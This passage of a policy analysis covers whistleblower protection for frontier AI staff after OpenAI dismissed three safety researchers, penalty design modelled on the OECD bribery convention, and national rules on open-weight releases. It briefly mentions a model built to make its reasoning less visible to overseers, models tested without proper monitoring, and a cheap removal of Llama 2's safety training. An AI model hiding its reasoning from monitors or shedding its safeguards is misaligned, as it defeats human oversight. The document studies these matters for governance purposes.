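The researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

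Later in the month, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) that OpenAI had suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing Signal messages. The inquiry reportedly began after a news article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The three deny leaking to the press or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

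Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). These points remain in dispute, as does whether the researchers' safety work influenced the decision to dismiss them.

### What each law would protect

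California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), protects whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has sponsors from both parties but has made little progress. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, lists the bill's referral to a committee in May 2025 as the last action. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still urging Congress to pass it in September 2026.

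| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | US Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, even if lawful | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, and acts that defeat its purpose | Breaches of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if lawful; weak security against theft |
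| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | The company's reporting channel, competent authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Burden of proof | The employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation; the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The worker shows a report and a later detriment; the employer must prove that it had another, justified reason | Same as California |
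| Remedy | Court orders and legal costs, on top of other remedies in state law | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, since they had investigated a serious incident. Whether it covers Wang would depend on her duties. The law's definition of a covered employee excludes many people who could discover a secret training run, such as an engineer who maintains the chips. It also excludes contractors, whom the California Legislature removed from the bill before passing it. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of illegal conduct, not reports of dangers that break no law.

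The three researchers wanted OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. A company that trains a model with less visible reasoning may not be breaking any law, so an employee who objected would need a statute that also covers dangers that are legal. SB 53 covers these only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. The Senate bill has no such minimum. The EU directive requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so the AI Act's exemption for research before release may leave some employees unprotected. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap, because companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

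The burden of proof would probably decide a case with mixed motives. Suppose a company dismisses an employee a month after she warned a manager about a dangerous test and broke a rule on messaging. In California, she would have to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for the messages alone, such as records of how it treated other people who broke the same rule. This division seems fair because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

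Another strength of SB 53 is that a judge can order a company to stop retaliating before the case is decided. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and can keep the order in force during an appeal. But the order cannot stop a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notices of employees' rights.

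The directive would probably not help someone whom OpenAI dismissed in California, because each EU country applies it through its own employment law.

### Talking to a private evaluator

The two laws and the bill do not list private evaluators, such as METR, among the people to whom an employee may report. Whether a conversation with METR would count as a report depends on how each text describes the people inside a company who can receive one.

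SB 53 protects a report to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate the problem. METR's staff were not OpenAI's employees, so Korbak's conversations with them would not qualify on their own. The Senate bill is looser. It protects a report to another individual "working for the employer" whom the whistleblower reasonably believes can investigate. A lawyer could argue that this includes an auditor OpenAI brought in to investigate the breach. OpenAI could reply that an independent auditor does not work for the company it audits, and a court might well agree.

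The EU directive lets a company hire an outside firm to run its internal reporting channel. A report to METR would be protected if OpenAI had given METR that role, but auditing one incident is a different job. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example where there is an imminent danger to the public interest, but it probably would not cover a private message to an evaluator under this rule because the message is not public. An employee could therefore have better protection for disclosing an imminent danger in a newspaper than for telling an expert in confidence.

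Greenblatt's case would be harder under all three texts because he was not OpenAI's auditor in the Hugging Face investigation. But an employee who tells an outsider about a danger may also have told a manager. If the company dismissed the employee for telling the manager, the American texts would protect that report whatever the outsider's status. The company could still argue that it acted only because of the messages to the outsider.

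There is a good case for protecting disclosures to some evaluators, especially since Illinois and the White House both want developers to use outside auditors. If employees can lose their jobs for answering an auditor's questions fully, the auditor will mostly learn what managers want it to know. But protecting disclosures to anyone who claims to be an evaluator would go too far, because a rival or a foreign spy could set up a safety group and ask for model designs.

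A workable compromise would be for the law to protect any relevant disclosure to an evaluator that the national authority had accredited and that had a legal duty to keep secrets. Companies could require employees to use a secure system, as long as managers could not read the messages, and could still discipline someone who sent unrelated designs. This rule would protect most of an auditor's ordinary work, but it would not settle the OpenAI case, because the content of those messages is in dispute.

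### A channel to the treaty body

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people report directly to the coalition's technical body through secure channels, anonymously if they wished. It covers employees, contractors, researchers, suppliers and officials who report in good faith on hidden chips, banned training, false declarations or other activities that could cause human extinction. Parties would have to set up compatible domestic channels and forbid retaliation, including prosecution and loss of a visa. They would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

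Such a channel matters because inspectors can measure chips and electricity but cannot see what managers know. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied, according to the letter, that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

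A direct channel matters most when the government itself is breaking the treaty. A national authority might ignore a report about a secret state laboratory, or pass the employee's name to the laboratory's director.

Protection can also change a company's incentives. Suppose 50 employees know about a secret training run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of a report falls to about 22%. With a gain of $50 million, as in the earlier example, the fine needed to deter the company would rise from about $79 million to about $226 million. The real effect is uncertain because employees influence one another, and one public dismissal could silence many of them.

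### Company secrets and classified work

Companies have good reasons to control what employees say. A leaked training method could help a rival, and an anonymous report may be mistaken or malicious. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying. Shortly before the dismissals, authorities arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to the Free Press Journal.

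The need to protect trade secrets justifies limits on what a whistleblower may disclose and to whom, but it does not justify letting the company decide whether a report may reach the authorities. An employee who reports an undeclared training run can usually give its location, dates and approximate size without revealing the training code. The treaty body would need rules for protecting trade secrets anyway, and it could apply them to whistleblowers' reports.

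Employees who do classified work are harder to protect. The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not protect someone who gave classified information to a person without clearance. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to national and EU law. SB 53 excludes dangers that come from the federal government's lawful activity. US intelligence employees can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to congressional committees, but these are all part of the government that may be breaking the treaty.

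Few governments would let their officials hand military secrets to an international body, which makes the direct channel in Scher and colleagues' draft unrealistic for most defence work. The treaty could instead list a few facts that no state may withhold from the treaty body, such as the existence, location and computing capacity of a large cluster. A whistleblower could lawfully report these facts but not what the armed forces used the chips for, though some states would refuse even this. If the treaty exempted military AI, as Trager and colleagues propose, employees at military sites would have little to report through the channel.

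### A minimum clause

The treaty clause should cover current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, whatever their duties, because someone who looks after servers may see more than a risk manager. The EU directive already covers all of these groups. Anyone with reasonable grounds for concern should be able to report a breach of the implementing law or a substantial and specific danger, even one that no law forbids. SB 53's threshold of 50 victims is too high for this purpose because it would exclude most early warnings.

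The law should protect employees who report to the national authority, the treaty body, accredited evaluators, or people inside the company who can act on the report. Employees should not have to tell the company first. California's burden of proof, fast court orders, and the Senate bill's remedies of reinstatement and double back pay would work well as a minimum. Countries could add more, such as rewards or a right to go to the press.

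Non-disclosure agreements need their own rule. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes a letter in which whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Senator Grassley, the bill's sponsor, argues in his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that such agreements deter people from approaching the government. The treaty should void any non-disclosure term that would prevent a protected report, including terms in old contracts and severance deals. Companies should also have to tell their staff that these terms are void, because an unenforceable clause can still frighten someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

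SB 53 lists no foreign or international authority among the recipients of protected reports, and the Senate bill does not say whether "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" includes a foreign one. Under the treaty, each party should treat a report to another party's authority, or to the treaty body, as if the employee had made it to a domestic authority. A company then could not avoid the rule by putting its employment contracts under another country's law. It should also be unable to sue in one country over a report that is protected in another.

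Foreign employees also need protection from immigration rules. A worker on an American H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has up to 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A court order for reinstatement may come much later, so national law should let a whistleblower stay in the country until the case ends.

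## Minimum penalties under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

A company whose secret training run is exposed by a whistleblower may still profit if the fine is smaller than its gain. The draft AI treaties leave the size of fines blank, and negotiators would struggle to agree on one sum for countries with very different economies and courts. Governments that wanted to stop companies from bribing foreign officials had the same difficulty in the 1990s. The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties without setting an amount. The phrase goes back to a European court case about maize.

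### From Greek maize to the AI Act

In 1986 the European Commission investigated two cargoes of maize exported from Greece to Belgium as Greek. The maize came from Yugoslavia, outside the European Community, so the importers owed a levy on it. The second cargo was 11,000 tonnes, according to the Advocate General's opinion (lagen.nu). Greece had not collected the levy or prosecuted the people involved, and Community law set no penalty for the fraud.

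The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Greece* (1989) let states choose their penalties, within limits. A state must punish breaches of Community law much as it punishes similar breaches of national law, and pursue them with the same diligence. The penalty must in any event be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Without that last requirement, a state that was lenient about fraud against its own treasury could have been equally lenient about fraud against the Community.

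EU governments used the phrase "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" in a 1995 convention on fraud against the Community budget, and the OECD convention used it two years later. Article 3 of the OECD convention keeps both parts of the court's test, since it also requires penalties for bribing a foreign official to be comparable to those for bribing a domestic one. Article 101 of the AI Act applies the same phrase to the fines the European Commission can impose on developers of general-purpose models.

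Judges and legislators have partly defined each of the words "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". An effective penalty has to work in practice, and in 2013 the EU Court of Justice held in a Romanian discrimination case that a purely symbolic sanction was not enough. The EU's 1993 fisheries rules called for proceedings that could take away the economic benefit of an offence.

A dissuasive penalty must leave the offender worse off than if it had obeyed. In 2014 the court considered a French law under which lenders that failed to check a borrower's finances lost the interest set in the contract but could still collect interest at a statutory rate. The court said the penalty was not genuinely dissuasive if the lender still received about as much as it would have under the contract.

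The requirement that penalties be "proportionate" limits how high they can be. The European Court of Justice held in *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (1992), a case about travellers' belongings, that penalties must not go beyond what is strictly necessary. This limit can conflict with deterrence. If authorities catch one offender in ten, a dissuasive fine has to be more than ten times the gain, and the company that pays it will call it disproportionate. An AI treaty could reduce the conflict by stating that courts may consider how hard a breach is to detect.

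The comparison with national law would be harder to use in an AI treaty, because most countries have no established offence that resembles an unreported training run. Negotiators could name a benchmark instead, such as each party's penalties for serious breaches of competition law. In the EU these reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Companies, proceeds and false records

Some legal systems reserve criminal law for human beings. Germany, for example, fines companies under its law on administrative offences. Article 2 of the convention therefore requires each party to make companies liable "in accordance with its legal principles", and the OECD's official commentaries confirm that a party without criminal liability for companies does not have to introduce it. Such a party must still provide non-criminal sanctions, including fines, that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive",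 the same standard that applies to criminal penalties. An AI treaty could adopt these provisions with few changes.

The convention also requires parties to be able to confiscate the bribe and its proceeds, or to impose a fine of comparable effect. The main proceeds of an illegal training run would be the model. The US Federal Trade Commission set a small precedent in 2021, when it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' photos.

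Article 8 requires penalties for false accounts that hide bribery. Prosecutors may find a fake invoice easier to prove than a corrupt conversation. By the end of 2024, parties had sanctioned at least 96 individuals and 128 companies in criminal proceedings for related offences such as false accounting and money laundering, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). The equivalent in an AI law would be a separate offence of falsifying or destroying compute logs, which would apply even if nobody could reconstruct what the chips had done.

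### What the formula achieved

Before the convention, several rich countries, including Germany and France, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. Now 46 parties have committed to treating such bribes as crimes. Enforcement has spread more slowly. The table combines figures from Compliance Week for 2011, BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *OECD Working Group on Bribery 2021 Annual Report* for 2020 and the OECD for 2024. The numbers of individuals and companies cover only criminal proceedings.

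| Up to the end of | Parties that had sanctioned anyone | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 14 of 38 | 210 | 90 |
| 2020 | 25 of 44 | 684 | 245 |
| 2024 | 30 of 46 (including civil and administrative cases) | 752 | 315 |

Sixteen parties had never reported a sanction for foreign bribery 25 years after the convention took effect. The number of individuals newly sanctioned each year has also fallen, from about 30 up to 2021 to about 22 since.

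The parties check one another through the OECD Working Group on Bribery, which evaluates each of them. The country under review cannot veto the findings, and the group publishes all its reports, whereas debates under the nuclear safety convention are confidential. Belga's *OECD* reports that Belgium had convicted five individuals since 2013 but sanctioned no company, and that the group urged tougher penalties. According to National Law Review, the group also found that one country's five-year time limit for cases against companies was too short and that many cases had expired. The limit for individuals was 15 years, so in one case prosecutors could pursue the employees but not their company.

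Sweden's problem, a low maximum fine, was closer to that of today's American AI laws. The group criticised Sweden's cap on corporate fines, 10 million kronor (roughly $1 million), as too low in 2012, and Sweden raised it to 500 million kronor in 2020. Governments can also leave the group's recommendations unfulfilled for years. By the time of a follow-up report, Spain had fully carried out 15 of the 70 recommendations it received in 2022, partly carried out 21 and not carried out 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

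Britain's experience shows that this method can be effective but slow. Britain ratified the convention in 1998 but still relied on bribery statutes passed between 1889 and 1916. To convict a company, prosecutors usually had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind". In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems over Saudi contracts, citing national security. Two years later the working group said it was seriously concerned, called for a new law and warned that business partners and development banks might start checking British companies more closely.

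The British government's table *Number of individuals and legal persons sanctioned or acquitted* (2013) lists five for the United Kingdom between 1999 and 2011, against 73 for Germany and 87 for the United States. The Bribery Act 2010 made failing to prevent bribery a corporate offence, punishable by an unlimited fine, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures. Domestic scandal probably mattered as much as the working group did, but the group gave reformers an outside verdict to cite. An AI law could use the same type of offence. A developer whose staff ran a secret training run would be liable unless it had proper controls, and prosecutors would not have to trace the order to the chief executive.

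Enforcement depends heavily on the United States. In an OECD study of 31 cases that several countries resolved together between 2008 and March 2026, the United States took part in every case and reached about 58% of the individual settlements, according to anticor.world (2026). In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American foreign-bribery law through an order whose title refers to "American Economic and National Security". Article 5 of the convention forbids parties to let national economic interest influence investigations or prosecutions.

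The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025) notes that other parties expressed concern and that the group asked the United States to report back in June. The convention gave them no way to make the United States do more. Enforcement resumed later that year on a smaller scale. The law firm Cahill counts 22 prosecutors in the responsible unit, a third fewer than at the end of 2024.

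Frontier AI is even more concentrated than foreign bribery, so if one government stopped enforcing its law, much of the industry could go unpunished. A treaty body should publish each party's enforcement figures every year, but fines alone would be a poor measure. With perhaps ten large developers in the world, a party might have imposed no sanctions because all its developers had complied. The number of inspections, information requests and investigations would better show whether the party was checking compliance.

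### Fines in current AI laws

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model is itself a breach. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Separate rules for AI systems allow fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

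The American states cap fines at fixed dollar amounts. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has the same limits. All three penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hides a critical incident breaks the law but faces no fine under them.

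Both of the older laws started with higher penalties. The California Legislature cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million before passing the bill. New York originally set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### What a month's head start is worth

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue releases a new model a month early by skipping evaluations that the AI Act and its own safety framework require. Assume the model raises revenue by 10% from the day of release, and the developer keeps half of the increase after paying to run it. The developer's normal revenue is about $4.17 billion a month, so the early release brings in an extra $417 million, including about $208 million in profit. This estimate excludes any customers it wins permanently from slower rivals.

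The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. The table assumes that every law is fully in force, the authority imposes the maximum fine, and the probability of detection is 50%.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Expected penalty | Expected penalty as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $750 million | 360% |
| California | $1 million | 0.002% | $0.5 million | 0.24% |
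| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $0.5 million | 0.24% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | $1.5 million | 0.72% |

The developer earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Even if all three states were certain to catch it and each imposed the maximum penalty for a first violation, it would pay $3 million and keep $205 million of its gain. The EU's fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 14%.

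A fixed maximum fine fails to deter large companies because the gain from a violation grows with the company's size while the fine stays capped. In this example, the gain is about 0.42% of annual revenue. If that share is the same for companies of other sizes, a fine of 3% of revenue has the same effect on all of them. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected total of the three states' first-violation fines is $1.5 million, which would deter only companies with revenue below $360 million. The fines apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so under these assumptions they would not deter any company they cover.

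Prosecutors could narrow the gap by counting many violations, since the penalties apply to each one. Even if detection were certain, they would need to prove at least 31 violations in each state for the penalties to exceed the gain. A developer might also lose customers, investors and government contracts because of a public lawsuit. That may well worry managers more than the fine, but it is a weak basis for a treaty because a developer that sells mainly to its own government may have little reputation to lose.

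The EU's figure is less reassuring than it looks in the table, because 3% is a maximum. If the Commission normally imposed a tenth of it, the developer would pay $150 million and still profit from the early release. The maximum also has to be high enough to deter breaches that are harder to detect. With a 5% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed 8.3% of turnover to deter the same gain.

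### A floor based on turnover

An AI treaty could require every party to let its courts or regulators fine companies up to at least a set percentage of worldwide turnover. This would set a minimum only for the maximum fine, so a judge could still impose less for filing a form late. The EU adopted this method for environmental crime. Its 2008 directive required only effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, and states' penalties remained too low and too uneven. The 2024 directive that replaced it requires states to set maximum corporate fines of at least 3% of worldwide turnover or €24 million for some offences, and at least 5% or €40 million for others.

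A penalty of 3% of turnover seems adequate for late or incomplete reports. Secret training runs justify a penalty closer to the 10% in EU competition law, because they are harder to find and potentially far more dangerous. The treaty should also keep a fixed alternative like the AI Act's €15 million, because a start-up with few sales would otherwise risk almost nothing. That amount is more than 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million.

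Basing fines on turnover can also make them too large. For a conglomerate with turnover of $400 billion, little of it from AI, a 3% fine for a breach by one small division would be $12 billion. But if the law counted only the division's turnover, a company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that sold nothing. It is better to count the whole group's turnover and let the regulator reduce the fine.

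Several parties might also punish the same breach. Ten fines of 3% would take 30% of a year's turnover, which few courts would consider proportionate. In bribery cases, authorities have learned to coordinate, beginning with the German and American settlements with Siemens in 2008. An AI treaty could require each party to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, provided the company had paid them.

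### Stopping the work

Fines arrive late, partly because of the procedure that precedes them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before fining it. Court challenges can add years. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

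A treaty on training would need a similar power to halt a run and lock the weights until an investigation ends. This would be the most useful penalty for an undeclared run because it could prevent a dangerous model from being completed. A mistaken halt would be expensive, since 30,000 idle chips would waste $1.44 million a day at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. The law should therefore allow a judge to review the order within days and require compensation if the authority acted without reasonable grounds.

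A company that ignores the order should face a daily fine larger than what it gains each day by continuing. Illinois sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. At the same chip price, $1,000 would pay for the use of about 21 chips for a day.

The penalty from suspending a licence also scales with the size of the company, since a bigger developer loses more revenue each day. In the example, taking the new model off the market for two months would cost the developer about twice what it gained from the early release. But suspension also harms customers. A government might hesitate to suspend a model that its hospitals or armed forces used every day, and the developer would know that. A threat to suspend permission to train new models is more credible because existing services could continue.

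### Personal liability of managers

The bribery convention requires prison terms for individuals that are long enough to allow extradition and legal assistance between countries. An AI treaty should require the same for deliberate offences, such as ordering a secret training run or falsifying compute records, because managers may treat a fine as shareholders' money but would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

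Under broad criminal liability, prosecutors would have to prove what a manager knew, and a company could blame a junior safety officer for a decision taken higher up. Capable people might also refuse the jobs that compliance depends on. A narrower rule could follow American accounting law. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. A similar rule could require a frontier developer's chief executive to certify the company's compute declarations and incident reports. Honest mistakes would not be a crime, but the chief executive would have a strong reason to ask how the engineers arrived at the figures.

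## How national laws treat the release of open-weight models

An order to take a model off the market works only while its developer controls every copy. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives up that control at release. It can delete its own download page, but it can't delete other people's copies, see how they use the model, or stop them from retraining it. If even one state permits such releases, people anywhere in the world can get the models.

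The cost of running a large model is not much of a barrier either. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. That just fits into the memory of eight H100 chips, which a user could rent for $16 an hour at $2 per chip.

### Three releases in late 2026

The French developer Mistral released the weights of its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model in late October (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within days (TechNode, 2026), and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared all three with closed models. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

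| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public agent tasks | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 (Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |

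The best open models match closed ones on some public coding tests but are far behind on long tasks. In October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. On the private coding tasks, Ergo and Kimi both beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models. Amazon has an interest in private tests that its own model does well on, but developers can't train for tests they haven't seen.

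Their training compute is harder to establish. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 60 days of training would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At half that speed, the total would be about 10²⁵. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which is a word or part of one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after 300 trillion. On these rough figures, Large 4 is probably above the EU's threshold, Ergo could be, and both are probably below the American states' threshold. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving much more training to Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters.

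The three companies released their models under different home-country rules, but the EU's AI Act can apply to all of them because offering a download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market.

### The European exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some requirements. They do not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

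Many open-weight models do not meet that last condition. For example, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use. Ergo comes with Amazon's own licence, which is not open-source and attaches conditions to some uses, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Mistral also planned a custom licence for Large 4. Both companies could therefore fall outside the exemption.

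The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If Large 4 is one, Mistral has the same duties as the developer of a closed model to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. But Mistral can't monitor or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so nearly all of the Act's benefit for an open-weight model has to come before release.

Testing before release may not cover the model that is eventually released. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing by developers, security experts and government authorities between the preview of its model and the publication of the weights. It spent the same three weeks on additional reinforcement learning, which Mistral reports raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. Unless the authorities also received the final version, they tested a noticeably weaker model than the one the public got. A law that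 requires testing should require it on the exact weights to be published, which the regulator could check with a digital fingerprint.

### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip price used above, a company could spend nearly $4 million on retraining Large 4 without becoming its legal developer.

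This rule is reasonable for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it can miss dangerous modifications, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A better rule would also make anyone who deliberately removed safeguards from a dangerous model and published the result responsible for it, regardless of how much compute they used.

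The three American state laws have no exemption for open weights. California's law counts making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so a large developer would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the weights of a frontier model. This requirement applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect when Amazon released Ergo, and no federal statute required Amazon to have the model tested or approved.

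The state laws are less clear about developers who modify existing models. They add later fine-tuning to the compute of the original run, so a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model might count as a frontier developer, though it could argue that it never trained the original. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have explicitly given the original developer duties for modified versions unless the new training used a very large amount of compute, initially at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Opponents said no company would publish weights on those terms.

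### China's approach

China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and a file of weights may not count as a service. Export law may matter more. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of these technologies, and licensing Chinese technology for use abroad counts as exporting it.

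The draft covers large models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten for capability, according to a state-media account described in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro probably meets the parameter test, so Moonshot may have had to register before publishing the weights. Registration would have done little to stop the release, since open-source AI releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as the company reports them, according to a ministry spokesperson's answers to the press. The spokesperson also said that the list would leave out technology already in the public domain.

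The registration form is also poorly suited to open-weight releases. It requires the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export, but a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot know any of these in advance.

Analysts had expected stricter rules, as Shen (2026) reported in July in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The October draft favours openness for now, but a government that already has a register and a list of thresholds could quickly end automatic approval.

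Chinese developers are setting some limits themselves. A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December requires a separate decision to release a model's weights, even if the model is already approved for online use (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). A law could sensibly copy this distinction, because filters and account bans protect only the online version.

### MIRI's cap on further training

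MIRI's draft treaty would limit what people may do with weights they have already downloaded. It would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, in addition to banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Because the draft lets people keep existing models, it also needs this cap on modifying them. Scher and colleagues point out that some of these models already exceed the limit for new training runs. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download either. If the draft limited only new models, a developer could start from one of these and keep improving it. The cap allows modest adaptation, but it is about one-seventieth of the threshold at which someone modifying Mistral's model would take on duties in the EU.

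A cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a released model would be difficult to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which an owner could keep without declaring them, would reach that amount in about ten weeks. National laws would also have to say how to count training by unconnected groups. If one group adds 6 × 10²² FLOP and publishes the result, and another group adds the same amount to that version, the model's total exceeds the cap even though each group stayed under it.

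### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open release value control over their own systems. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data abroad, and no foreign government can switch the model off. The American order in June to withdraw Anthropic's newest models gave other countries a practical reason to care about this control. Mistral markets Large 4 mainly as a way to keep it.

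Open weights also put downward pressure on prices. Moonshot charges half as much for its open-weight model as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, and other companies can host Moonshot's model and charge even less. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings without the developer's permission and publish faults the developer would rather hide. If governments restricted open release, a few large companies would decide who could use or examine the best models.

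Critics reply that a dangerous release of open weights cannot be corrected, whereas a closed developer that learns criminals are using its model can ban their accounts or change its filters the same day. They consider a needless month's delay the lesser mistake, because it only makes users wait.

The case for restricting a release depends largely on how much it would add to what attackers can already do. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them, but the models it considered were far weaker than today's.

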